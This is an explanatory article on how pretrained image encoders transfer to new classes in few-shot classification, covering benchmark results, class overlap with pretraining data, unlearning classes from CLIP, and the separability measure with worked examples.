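# How well pretrained image representations transfer to new classes in few-shot learning, and how transferability is measured

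## The few-shot setting and the uneven results it produces

Few-shot image classification means sorting images into categories using only a handful of labelled examples of each. A neural network trained from scratch on so few images would mostly memorise them, so practitioners usually start from a pretrained image encoder, a network already trained on a large image collection for another purpose. Such an encoder can often tell apart categories it was not trained to name, such as mushroom species, leaf diseases or types of land cover in satellite pictures, but it does this much better for some sets of categories than for others. Researchers who study transferability try to explain those differences and to predict them with little computation.

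An encoder turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors for a set of images are called their features, or their representation. In Meta's DINOv3 family, the vector has 384 numbers for the smallest model and 4,096 for the largest, according to the model list in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026). A single number need not mean anything to a person, but the positions of the vectors relative to each other matter. If the vectors for photographs of one orchid species are close together and those for another species are elsewhere, a very simple rule can separate the two.

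Encoders are usually pretrained in one of three ways. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict labels that people have given to every image. The standard dataset is ImageNet, whose common version has 1,000 categories and a little over a million images. The network's last layer scores the pretraining classes. For a new task, researchers remove that layer and usually take the output of the layer before it as the features, as *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (Bontonou, Béthune and Gripon, 2020) describes.

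Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels because it derives the training task from the images themselves. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in image patches hidden during training. The DINO models learn to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. Image-text pretraining uses captions, and the network learns to place an image and its caption near each other in a shared space. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Because CLIP also has a text encoder, it can perform zero-shot classification, which means classifying an image by comparing it with the class names, without any labelled images.

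The pretraining classes are the categories of images used to train the encoder, with or without labels. Many papers call them base or source classes. The new classes, also called novel or target classes, are the ones to recognise after pretraining.

### Few-shot tasks, and three ways to use an encoder

A few-shot task, or episode, is a classification problem made by drawing some new classes and a few labelled images of each. The number of classes is called the way, and the number of labelled images per class is called the shot. The classifier learns from the labelled images, called the support set, and the experimenter tests it on other images of the same classes, called the query set.

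For example, mini-ImageNet, a small benchmark cut from ImageNet, has 64 classes for pretraining, 16 for validation and 20 for drawing tasks, with 600 images per class. A 5-way 5-shot task uses five of the 20 classes, picked at random, and five labelled images of each, 25 in all. Bontonou and colleagues usually tested on 50 more images per class. There are 15,504 ways to choose five classes from 20, and an enormous number of possible support sets for each choice, so an encoder's reported accuracy on mini-ImageNet is always an average over many tasks.

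The simplest way to use an encoder $f$ is the nearest-class-mean classifier. It averages the feature vectors of the $K$ support images of class $c$,

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(x_i^{c}),$$

and gives a query image $x$ the class whose mean is closest, the one with the smallest $\|f(x)-\mu_c\|$. Nothing is left to train. A linear probe also leaves the encoder fixed, but learns a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class and picks the class with the highest score $w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c$. Fine-tuning goes further and continues to train the encoder's own weights on the support set, which moves the feature vectors themselves.

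To illustrate the difference, suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per image, and the 2-way 1-shot task is to tell herons from cranes given one labelled photograph of each. The encoder maps the heron photograph to (1, 4) and the crane photograph to (5, 2). With one example per class, each class mean is that example's vector. The results for four query images are as follows.

| Query image | Features | Squared distance to heron | Squared distance to crane | Prediction |
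|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | (2, 3) | 2 | 10 | heron |
| Heron | (1, 5) | 1 | 25 | heron |
| Crane | (6, 3) | 26 | 2 | crane |
| Crane | (3, 4) | 4 | 8 | heron (wrong) |

Accuracy is 75%. If we replace the labelled crane with another crane photograph, at (4, 4), the squared distance from the last query to the labelled crane falls to 1. All four predictions are then correct, so accuracy rises to 100%, although the encoder, classes and queries are the same. If all the cranes were within one unit of (9, 0), far from every heron, accuracy would not depend on which crane was labelled. The more a class scatters relative to its distance from neighbouring classes, the more accuracy depends on which examples happen to be labelled.

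In this example a linear probe would not help. The nearest-class-mean rule divides the plane along the line halfway between the two support points, here $2x - y = 3$ (with $x$ and $y$ the two features). Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights gives the same line because it is fitted to only those two points. With more shots, the probe can tilt the line to fit how the classes scatter.

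*Knowledge Fermentation* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) compared the nearest-class-mean rule with the linear probe on image datasets, using five fixed encoders. At one shot the two were nearly equal, averaging 51.9% and 52.2%, but the linear probe's lead grew with more shots. At four shots the nearest-class-mean rule averaged 68.6% and the linear probe 71.0%, and at sixteen they averaged 76.3% and 81.2%.

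The gain from fine-tuning depends on the images. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on CLIP's image encoder. Fine-tuning raised the average accuracy over ten datasets from 77.2% to 81.0%. The gain was only 0.4 points on flowers, where the probe already scored 95.5%, but 8.4 points on diseased leaves and 8.1 on hand-drawn doodles. Luo and colleagues also examined why the network did not overfit a few dozen images despite having tens of millions of weights. They found that fine-tuning barely changed the weights, with the change in each block of the network having a norm between 0.01 and 0.07. They interpret this as a built-in restraint that keeps the network close to its pretrained state. That is plausible, but the small size of the change does not by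 itself prove that it prevented overfitting.

### One encoder, very different scores

The main comparison of encoders by Luo and colleagues shows the unevenness most clearly. They fine-tuned ten encoders on tasks with 2 to 15 classes and at most ten labelled images per class, and averaged accuracy over 600 random tasks per dataset. Random guessing would score about 17%. Accuracies for seven of the ten encoders appear below, in per cent. The 95% confidence intervals are at most ±1.5 points.

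| Dataset | ResNet-50 | MAE-base | ConvNeXt-B | BiT-R101 | CLIP-base | DINOv2-small | DINOv2-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining* | *labels, 1M images* | *no labels, 1M* | *labels, 1M* | *labels, 14M* | *captions, 400M* | *no labels, 142M* | *no labels, 142M* |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings of objects) | 63.6 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 68.2 | 80.4 | 75.1 | 79.8 |
| DTD (textures) | 69.3 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
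| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 74.3 | 86.3 | 88.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 89.8 | 93.0 |
| Flowers | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 99.6 | 96.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 76.7 | 88.2 | 89.1 | 89.4 | 95.4 | 90.3 | 93.9 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 84.1 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 87.7 |
| Quick Draw (doodles) | 64.8 | 72.6 | 75.1 | 71.9 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 79.6 |
| Fungi | 47.6 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 67.9 | 54.8 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
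| Plant Disease | 72.5 | 85.9 | 84.2 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 89.8 | 91.8 |
| Aircraft | 51.7 | 52.3 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 78.8 | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| *Average* | *68.9* | *77.4* | *77.9* | *79.5* | *82.7* | *82.8* | *85.3* |

DINOv2-base has the best average, but it misclassifies about one flower in a thousand and three aircraft in ten. Those error rates differ by nearly 30 points, more than the 16.4 points between the best and worst averages in the table.

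The ranking of the encoders also changes from dataset to dataset. CLIP beats DINOv2-base on aircraft, 78.8% to 70.3%, but loses to it on fungi, 54.8% to 74.9%. CLIP and the smaller DINOv2 have nearly the same average, 82.7% and 82.8%, yet CLIP is 11.5 points ahead on aircraft and 15.1 behind on fungi. Their averages are therefore little help in choosing between them for either dataset, where the choice makes a large difference. On satellite images, the choice of encoder hardly matters. MAE, trained on about a million unlabelled images, scores 88.1%, and CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned ones, scores 88.5%.

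Some datasets do have tasks with fewer classes, but this cannot explain most of the pattern. EuroSAT has only six classes in the pool from which Luo and colleagues drew these tasks, so its tasks can never have more than six. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues, however, used every class of each dataset at once. Their nearest-class-mean classifier, averaged over encoders and shots, reached 87.9% on 102 kinds of flower but 54.1% on BloodMNIST, a set of microscope images with eight types of blood cell.

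The scores in CLIP's column are not directly comparable with the others, because they come from fine-tuning its image and text encoders together, with the class names as an extra source of information. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder alone, it scored 70.7% on aircraft, level with DINOv2-base, so CLIP's lead there does not show that its image features separate aircraft better. On fungi, whose species names are mostly rare Latin terms, the image encoder alone scored 58.9%, slightly better than the 54.8% for both encoders together. The names were still of some use on fungi, since training only the text encoder gave 62.5%.

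Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, put a figure on the worth of a name. In their model the images of a class scatter around its true mean with variance $\sigma^2$, and the vector of the class name is a noisy observation of the same mean with variance $\tau^2$. The best estimate of the mean from $n$ images with average $\bar{x}$ and a name vector $t$ is then

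$$\hat{m} = \frac{n\,\bar{x} + \kappa\, t}{n + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2},$$

so the name counts as $\kappa$ extra labelled images. When they looked for the value that worked best, they found 4 for CLIP and 8 for PE-Core, a newer image-text encoder. At $\kappa = 4$ the name carries four fifths of the weight at one shot and one fifth at sixteen. A one-shot comparison between an image-text encoder and an image-only one is therefore to a large extent a comparison between having the names and not having them.

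Newer encoders have raised scores, but results are still uneven across datasets. Bensaid and colleagues used the larger PE-Core model with class names and a linear probe, on tasks that contain every class of each dataset. Their one-shot score averaged 87.1% over eleven datasets, but was 96.5% on flowers and 70.3% on aircraft. At sixteen shots, the scores were 99.8% on flowers and 82.3% on aircraft.

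An encoder's ranking can also depend on how it is adapted. Bensaid and colleagues trained linear probes on MAE and the original DINO, which share an architecture and were pretrained on the same ImageNet images. At sixteen shots, the MAE probe scored 52.0% and the DINO probe 74.2%. But when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned encoders, MAE's average score was within 0.6 points of the best ImageNet-1K encoder's. MAE's features evidently work poorly without fine-tuning but are easy to improve with it, so any assessment of an encoder has to be reported with the adaptation method used.

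### Three questions that need different measures

The question "How well does this encoder transfer?" can mean at least three things, and a measure that works for one may be useless for another.

Each column of the table shows one encoder's results on different classes. To find which new classes suit an encoder, researchers measure how those classes lie in its feature space. One measure is separability, which Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2024), in *On Transfer in Classification*, define as the number of pairs of new classes that linear classifiers trained on other pairs can already tell apart within a set error. They used it to pick out easy and hard pairs of mini-ImageNet's new classes. In 2-way 1-shot tasks, the nearest-class-mean classifier averaged 94% accuracy on the easy pairs, 86% on the hard ones and 87% on all pairs. Other measures compare the scatter within classes with the distance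 between their means, as in the heron example. For single tasks, *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2019) introduced a "hardness" score based on where the query features lie relative to the support features. For a given way and shot, accuracy fell roughly linearly as hardness rose.

Along a row, the classes stay fixed and the encoder changes. This is the comparison a user needs when choosing a pretrained model for a particular dataset. Fine-tuning every candidate would identify the best one but takes a lot of compute, so researchers have devised transferability scores, which take little compute to calculate from features and labels and are meant to rank the encoders as fine-tuning would. Researchers usually test a score by measuring how well the two rankings agree, often with weighted Kendall's tau, which penalises mistakes near the top most. A score could rank the encoders perfectly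 on both an aircraft dataset and a fungi dataset without indicating which dataset is harder.

It seems fair to treat difficulty as a property of the classes only among encoders pretrained on much the same images. *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty* (2021) found that the difficulty of a task depended little on the network architecture or the training algorithm. Bontonou and colleagues measured how much each pair of new classes in mini-ImageNet overlaps in feature space. The overlaps correlated at 0.93 between two encoders with different architectures, both trained on the same pretraining classes. Luo and colleagues tested five encoders trained on ImageNet-1K, two with labels and three without, not counting the dated ResNet-50. These five stay within 5.4 points of one another on every dataset. The large reversals appear between encoders with different pretraining data, such as CLIP and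 DINOv2.

A third question is which pretraining classes suit a given set of new classes. The table only hints at an answer. BiT-R101, trained on the 14-million-image version of ImageNet, beats ConvNeXt-B by 8.8 points on flowers and 7.1 on fungi and loses by 6.4 on sketches, but the two differ in architecture as well as in data. A proper test varies only the pretraining classes, and the matching measure has to relate two sets of classes. *Learning to Select Base Classes for Few-shot Classification* (2020) addresses how to choose pretraining classes from 400 candidates, whether or not the new classes are known in advance. *Few and Fewer* (2024) describes a simple method for when they are known. One runs the new images through the original network with its final layer still attached, averages the probability it assigns to each pretraining class, keeps the 50 classes with the highest averages,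 and fine-tunes the encoder on those.

Separability can be used here too, which is one reason the questions get mixed up. Baena and colleagues also kept the classes to be recognised fixed, using the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and trained on every subset of four classes and every subset of six, 210 of each. The count then ranks training classes, whereas in their mini-ImageNet experiment, where the training pairs stayed fixed, it ranked the new classes.

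## What it means for a class to be unseen

Measures of transfer concern classes that are new to the encoder, but a class can be new, or "unseen", in at least four senses:

- The label is new: no pretraining image came with that class as its label.
- The test images are new: the pretraining data contained neither the test images nor near-copies of them.
- The concept is new: the pretraining data contained no pictures of that kind of thing, with or without a label.
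- The domain is new: the pretraining data contained no images of that type, such as satellite pictures, microscope slides or drawings.

If the concept is new, the label and the test images must be new too, but both can also be new when the concept is familiar. For example, an encoder may have trained on thousands of unlabelled orchid photographs, none of them in the test set. Whether the domain is new does not depend on whether the concept is. A doodle of a cat shows a familiar concept but may be in a new domain, and a rare mushroom may be a new concept even if the encoder has trained on many photographs.

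### How new the usual test classes are

Whether the test classes in the mini-ImageNet benchmark are unseen depends on how the encoder was trained. *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (2020) describes the benchmark's 100 classes as a random sample from ImageNet. If an encoder trains only on the 64 pretraining classes, the labels, images and concepts of the 20 test classes are all new to it. Some of those concepts may still closely resemble training concepts, since a random split can put one dog breed in the training set and another in the test set. The larger tieredImageNet reduces this problem by sorting 608 classes into 34 broad categories and keeping each category on one side of the split.

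The ImageNet encoders that people download have usually trained on all 1,000 classes, including mini-ImageNet's 20 test classes. They have probably trained on the test images too, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so most of mini-ImageNet's 600 images per class must come from the training set. The same problem affects video research, where few-shot methods often start from ImageNet weights. *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Video Classification* (2021) points out that such a network may have trained on hundreds of examples of a supposedly new class.

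A self-supervised encoder is trained on ImageNet without labels, so the labels of ImageNet test classes are new to it, but its training data included more than a thousand images of each class. Its score therefore shows how well unlabelled training organised images of classes in the training data, and is weak evidence about classes absent from that data.

It is harder to say whether the flower classes are unseen for CLIP, because OpenAI has not published the training data. CLIP's developers searched for duplicates and, according to *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024), found no overlap that significantly improved accuracy on the flower, aircraft or texture datasets. As far as outsiders can tell, the test images are therefore mostly new. But the concepts are not new to CLIP. Given only the names of the 102 classes, it correctly classifies 70.8% of the flower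 images, which it could hardly do unless its training captions had linked such names with such flowers.

Familiarity with a concept is also a matter of degree. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared CLIP models trained on four public datasets and found that zero-shot accuracy on a concept rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in its frequency in the training data. Dividing concepts into seen and unseen is therefore rather crude for encoders trained on web data.

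| Encoder's training data | Test classes | Labels | Test images | Concepts | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 mini-ImageNet classes, with labels | mini-ImageNet's other 20 | new | new | new, some with close relatives | familiar |
| ImageNet-1K, with labels | the same 20 | familiar | mostly familiar | familiar | familiar |
| ImageNet-1K, without labels | the same 20 | new | mostly familiar | familiar | familiar |
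| ImageNet-1K, with labels | ImageNet-Sketch | familiar | new | familiar | largely new |
| CLIP's web images and captions | Flowers | familiar from captions | mostly new, as far as known | familiar | familiar |

A task can be hard even when the model saw its class labels in pretraining. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B, trained with ImageNet labels, scored 16 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's own classes, than on flowers, even though hardly any of the flowers have a class in ImageNet-1K.

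### Taking the overlap out of a benchmark

When the pretraining data are public, researchers can remove overlapping classes from the test. *Few-Shot Few-Shot Learning and the role of Spatial Attention* (2020) did this for an encoder trained on Places, a dataset of scenes. The researchers ran mini-ImageNet's images through the Places classifier and looked for classes whose images mostly received the same scene label. They then checked the names and pictures by hand and removed six classes, two of them from the test set. One of those two was school bus, which is not a label in Places. Many of the Places pictures of bus stations contain buses, however, so comparing class names alone could have missed the overlap.

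Comparing names can also exaggerate overlap. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) compared ImageNet-1K's class names with those of Meta-Album, a collection of datasets from different domains, and found significant similarities even for remote sensing. But a harbour photographed from a quay looks little like one photographed from a satellite, so a class whose concept appeared in pretraining can still come from a new domain.

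Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, built a benchmark of new concepts for encoders trained on ImageNet-1K. They started from the 21,841 concepts in the full ImageNet and removed the 1,000 training classes, along with every broader category containing one of them. For example, they removed "cat" because "tiger cat" is a training class. Further filtering left 5,146 candidates, from which they formed five sets of 1,000. They also tested CLIP and other encoders trained on web data, but warned that they could not be sure the concepts were new to those encoders.

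### Removing classes from CLIP

Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, tried to solve this problem by removing the test classes from CLIP itself. They argue that ordinary few-shot tests mainly measure how well a method uses what CLIP has already learned about the classes. Such tests may be a poor guide to how well the method would perform on a class such as an emerging disease, which it has to learn from the labelled examples.

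Retraining CLIP without the classes would be the obvious solution, but it needs enormous computing power and the unpublished dataset. Kravets and colleagues therefore used machine unlearning, which alters a trained network to remove the effect of some of its data. Their method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), compares two sets of images. The forget set contains training images from the dataset they want to remove, and the retain set contains images from three or four other datasets. For each weight $\theta_i$, they calculate how sensitive the classification error is to that weight on the forget set, $F_{f,i}$, and on the retain set, $F_{r,i}$. Each value is an average squared gradient. The weight then changes as follows:

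$$\theta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min\!\left(\dfrac{\lambda F_{r,i}}{F_{f,i}},\,1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } F_{f,i} > \alpha F_{r,i},\\[2mm] \theta_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\alpha$ determines which weights shrink, and $\lambda$ determines by how much. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight that matters 20 times as much for the forget set shrinks to a twentieth of its size, while one that matters five times as much is unchanged.

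*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that researchers often confuse. "Untraining" removes the influence of particular examples, while "unlearning" removes the whole concept those examples represent. Kravets and colleagues need unlearning because they do not know which flower pictures CLIP trained on. They use the benchmark's pictures as stand-ins for all of them.

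They removed seven datasets from CLIP, one at a time: dogs, cars, flowers, birds, aircraft, human actions and the everyday objects of Caltech101. Average accuracy on five other datasets, kept as a check, fell by less than 3 points. They then applied 13 published few-shot methods to the altered CLIP. Ten of these mainly learn prompts, which are extra vectors fed into the encoders alongside the class name or image. Of the other three, CLIP-Adapter adds small layers after the encoder, CLIP-LoRA makes compact changes to the encoder's weights, and TaskRes adds a learned vector to each class's text vector. Kravets and colleagues also tested their own method, SEPRES, which combines prompts with added vectors like those of TaskRes. In total, they ran 5,880 experiments across 14 methods, seven datasets, five shot settings, three random seeds and four strengths of unlearning.

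Accuracy fell sharply even at the mildest unlearning strength. Averaged over datasets and shots, the accuracy of the prompt-learning method CoOp fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. Kravets and colleagues report an average fall of 55% for the 13 published methods, but their full results show a fall of 58 percentage points, from 70.6% to 12.7%, or about 82% of the original accuracy. The average fall is 55 points only if it includes SEPRES, which fell only from 75.4% to 56.4%.

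Unlearning lowers CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy over the seven datasets from 62.3% to 3.5%. The results list the lower figure as 0.035, directly above few-shot accuracies in per cent, but it must be a fraction. If it were a percentage, the matching aircraft figure of 0.009 would mean less than one correct answer on a test set of about 3,300 images. Random guessing would average about 0.8%, so the altered CLIP still does about four times as well as chance. It scores 0.9% on aircraft, which is roughly chance, but 8.0% on Caltech101, about eight times chance.

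### Did CLIP lose the classes or only their names?

A network can stop predicting a class while its features still separate that class from others, so low zero-shot accuracy does not prove that CLIP is in the state it would be in if it had never been trained on the classes. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) reports this separation for several unlearning methods on ordinary image classifiers. The methods mostly turned the final layer's weights for the forgotten class away from the class's features, which stayed clustered. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang and Lee, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after testing 12 methods. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), researchers removed 100 ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50, and the features of every altered network remained closer to the original network's than to those of a network retrained without the classes.

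However, recovering a class with a linear probe is not enough to show that unlearning failed, because good features transfer and a probe can often recognise a class that the encoder never trained on. The right comparison is with a network retrained from scratch without the class. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made this comparison for SSD, the method that Kravets and colleagues used. They removed one class from a ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the network's own accuracy on the class fell to 0%. A linear probe on its features still scored 70.2% on the class, against 98.2% for the original network and 45.1% for a retrained one. SSD therefore lowered the probe's accuracy only about half as much as retraining did. When trained further on five images of the class, the SSD network recovered it in 25 to 35 passes, while retrained networks took 44 to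 48.

Those experiments used a small classifier, but the CLIP results show similar signs. With 16 labelled images per class, SEPRES scored 97.6% on flowers after unlearning and 97.5% before. On Caltech101, six of the published methods scored between 17.3% and 18.2% after unlearning, down from between 95.5% and 96.4% on the original CLIP. Such similar scores would be odd unless the six methods shared an obstacle, and all six get their class vectors from the text encoder. TaskRes and SEPRES, which can correct those vectors directly, reached 59.8% and 94.8%. The most likely explanation is that unlearning damaged the link from class names to images more than the image features. A linear probe on the image encoder alone would test this, but the 13 methods don't include one.

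Kravets and colleagues anticipated the objection and tested it. They trained small CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet, leaving out either the dogs, the birds or the vehicles. They also trained a model on all of ImageNet and removed the same groups by unlearning. If unlearning works, few-shot methods should score about the same on both kinds of model. The scores below are percentages averaged over the three groups.

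| | Classes left out of training | Classes unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| 13 published methods, 16 shots | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| TaskRes, 16 shots | 8.8 | 16.4 |
| SEPRES, 16 shots | 24.0 | 41.8 |

Kravets and colleagues conclude that the two treatments have a similar effect. Most of the published methods do score similarly under both, but nearly all of those scores are too low to differ much. SEPRES, the one method that learns the classes reasonably well, scores nearly 18 points higher with the unlearned model than with a model that never trained on them. Since the unlearned model relearns the classes better despite being worse at naming them beforehand, the results fit what suppression would produce.

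The check therefore supports only the conclusion that most of these methods do badly when CLIP cannot already connect the class names with the images. Their score on classes truly absent from CLIP's training data could be higher or lower than 12.7%, because surviving image features would raise the measured score and damage to the text encoder would lower it. Models trained on about a million ImageNet pictures are also too weak to establish how the original CLIP would behave.

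### What ImageNet classes can show about an ImageNet encoder

Many transfer studies compute their measures on classes taken from ImageNet, so what the results mean depends on the encoder's training data. For example, Baena and colleagues' separability measure counts the class pairs that an encoder separates, and mini-ImageNet's 20 test classes form 190 pairs. If the encoder was trained with labels on all of ImageNet, it was already trained to separate all 190 pairs, so a high count would partly reflect success at the original task.

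Gao and colleagues' retrained networks indicate how large this effect can be. The table compares accuracy (in per cent) on the same classes when the network was trained on them and when it was not. The nearest-class-mean rule and the linear probe both learned from the full set of labelled images.

| Classes left out | Nearest class mean: trained on them | Left out | Linear probe: trained on them | Left out |
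|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 93.9 | 37.1 | 94.0 | 67.3 |
| 10 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.7 | 43.2 | 75.9 | 60.9 |
| 20 of 200 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 65.0 | 44.3 | 66.1 | 30.4 |

These falls of 15 to 57 points are too large to ignore, though they are probably larger than those in a typical few-shot task. The omitted classes here had to compete with classes the network had trained on, whereas all the classes in a mini-ImageNet task are equally new.

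A study that uses classes from the pretraining data can test whether low spread within classes is correlated with low few-shot error. It can also find which classes a particular encoder confuses. It cannot show that spread predicts accuracy on new classes, because supervised training pulls together the features of images from its own classes and may do this much less for other classes. It also does not compare supervised and self-supervised ImageNet encoders fairly, because only the supervised encoder was trained on the labels used in the test.

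Encoders trained on web data require similar care. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) notes that some models may have seen more of the test images in pretraining than others, which makes comparisons between them unfair. Removing those images would solve only part of the problem, because thousands of other pictures of the same concepts could remain.

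## Separability: counting the class pairs a representation can split

A linear classifier trained to separate two classes often separates other pairs too. For example, a boundary between cats and trucks may also separate dogs from cars. Baena and colleagues introduced separability, a measure that counts how many pairs of new classes can be split by boundaries learned from other pairs. They also present a small theory of which classifiers make others redundant.

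### Which splits make others redundant

In the theory, each class is a set of points, and a split divides the whole space into two parts. (Baena and colleagues call a split a "model", which is easy to confuse with the network.) A split separates two classes if one class lies entirely in one part and the second lies entirely in the other. If a class has points in both parts, the split does not separate it from any other class.

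Let $\mathcal{C}(M)$ be the set of class pairs that a split $M$ separates. If $\mathcal{C}(M') \subseteq \mathcal{C}(M)$, then $M$ is at least as expressive as $M'$, written $M' \le M$. Two splits are equivalent if they separate the same pairs. The order is partial, because two splits can't be ranked if each separates a pair that the other misses.

The theory assigns each pair of classes the split learned from that pair. In an example with four CIFAR-10 classes, the splits learned from cat/truck and cat/automobile were equivalent. Both were more expressive than the splits learned from dog/truck and dog/automobile, which were therefore redundant.

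The fundamental number $\mathcal{F}(C)$ is the smallest number of splits that together separate every pair. For $n$ classes,

$$\log_2 n \;\le\; \mathcal{F}(C) \;\le\; \frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

To prove the lower bound, we give each class a 0 or 1 for each split, depending on which part it lies in. A class that straddles a boundary can take either digit. If $k$ splits separate every pair of classes, no two classes have the same string of $k$ digits. There are only $2^k$ such strings, so $2^k \ge n$.

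The upper bound holds because one split per pair is always enough. Baena and colleagues give an example that reaches this bound, in which every class consists of one odd and one even number. The split for each pair puts those two classes on opposite sides and divides every other class into its odd and its even number. Each split separates only its own pair, so all of them are needed. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the fundamental number must lie between 4 and 45.

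### Four classes at the corners of a square

Suppose four classes cluster tightly around the corners of a square, with A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0), C at (0, 4) and D at (4, 4). For each pair, the learned boundary is the line halfway between the two classes.

| Learned from | Line | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|
| A/B or C/D | $x = 2$ | A/B, A/D, B/C, C/D |
| A/C or B/D | $y = 2$ | A/C, A/D, B/C, B/D |
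| A/D | $x + y = 4$ | A/D |
| B/C | $x = y$ | B/C |

The lines $x=2$ and $y=2$ together separate all six pairs, so the two diagonal lines are redundant. No single line can separate all six, so the fundamental number is 2, which equals $\log_2 4$.

Baena and colleagues call a pair fundamental if every split that separates it is equivalent to the pair's own. In the square, the four sides are fundamental and the two diagonals are not. They also state a theorem that the fundamental number equals the number of fundamental pairs, counting pairs with equivalent splits once. This holds for the square, where the four sides share two lines, but it is false in general. For example, suppose three classes sit at the corners of a triangle, and the split for A/B cuts off A, the split for B/C cuts off B and the split for A/C cuts off C. Any two of these splits separate all three pairs, so the fundamental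 number is 2. But each pair has two non-equivalent splits that separate it, so no pair is fundamental and the theorem would give 0. The mistake doesn't affect the bounds or the count used in the experiments.

### Allowing for errors

Real classes overlap, so Baena and colleagues restrict the splits to hyperplanes $w \cdot x + b = 0$ and tolerate some error. If $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the features of random images from two classes, the error of the hyperplane is

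$$P_{\text{err}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(P[\,w\cdot X_i + b < 0\,] + P[\,w\cdot X_j + b \ge 0\,]\Big),$$

with class $i$ assigned to the positive side. The hyperplane separates the classes if this error is below a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.

The tolerance can change the count a lot. In the square, the line $x+y=4$ runs through the middle of classes B and C. When used to separate A from B, it classifies all of A and half of B correctly, so its error is 0.25. This line separates only A/D at a tolerance of 0.2, but every pair except B/C at 0.3.

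Given a set of training classes and a set of new ones, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier, called a head, on the fixed features of each pair of training classes. With $N$ training classes there are $N(N-1)/2$ heads.
2. Run every head on the labelled images of the new classes.
3. For each pair of new classes and each head, assign one class to the side where its average output lies, and the other class to the opposite side.
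4. Find the share of images on the wrong side. If it is below $\varepsilon$, the head separates the pair.
5. Count the pairs that at least one head separates.

The heads are not trained on the new classes, whose labels are used only to check the result. If A/B were the only training pair in the square, the single head would be $x=2$ and the separability would be 4 out of 6.

Raw counts from different datasets are not comparable, because the maximum is 45 pairs for ten classes and 19,900 for two hundred. Dividing each count by its maximum corrects for this, but the result still depends on the tolerance. For an experiment on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, the paper gives the tolerance as 0.25 in the text and 0.025 in a table caption. If two classes have normal distributions with the same standard deviation, their means must be at least 1.35 standard deviations apart to pass at 0.25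 and 3.92 apart to pass at 0.025.

The count also depends on the number of heads. Adding a training class can raise the count but never lower it, because one head is enough to split a pair. Mini-ImageNet's 64 pretraining classes give 2,016 heads, and tieredImageNet's 351 give 61,425.

### Does the count predict what training will do?

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and two encoders pretrained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a DINO vision transformer. For each subset of four or six classes, Baena and colleagues counted how many of the 45 class pairs the subset's heads could separate. They then fine-tuned the encoder on that subset and counted again. In a harder version of the test, they instead trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the subset, so the second count came from a network unrelated to the pretrained encoder. With ResNet-50 as the pretrained encoder, the correlations between the two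 counts were as follows:

| Subsets | Training before the second count | Whole subsets | Averaged by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 classes | fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 classes | fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 classes | from scratch | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 classes | from scratch | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 4 classes | from scratch | 0.86 | 0.92 |
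| MNIST (handwritten digits), 4 classes | from scratch | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The last column uses each class's average count over all subsets that contain it. With DINO, the fine-tuning correlations in this column were even higher, 0.96 for four classes and 0.95 for six. But these figures overstate how well the method works, because each is computed from only ten points, and each point averages 84 or 126 subsets, which removes most of the noise. Someone choosing a subset to train on needs the whole-subset figures. A correlation of 0.47 means the first count explains about 22% of the variation in the second.

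Both columns give correlations between two separability counts. Baena and colleagues call the second count "performance", but it is the same measure taken on a different network. The correlations therefore show that the count partly persists through training, not that it predicts accuracy.

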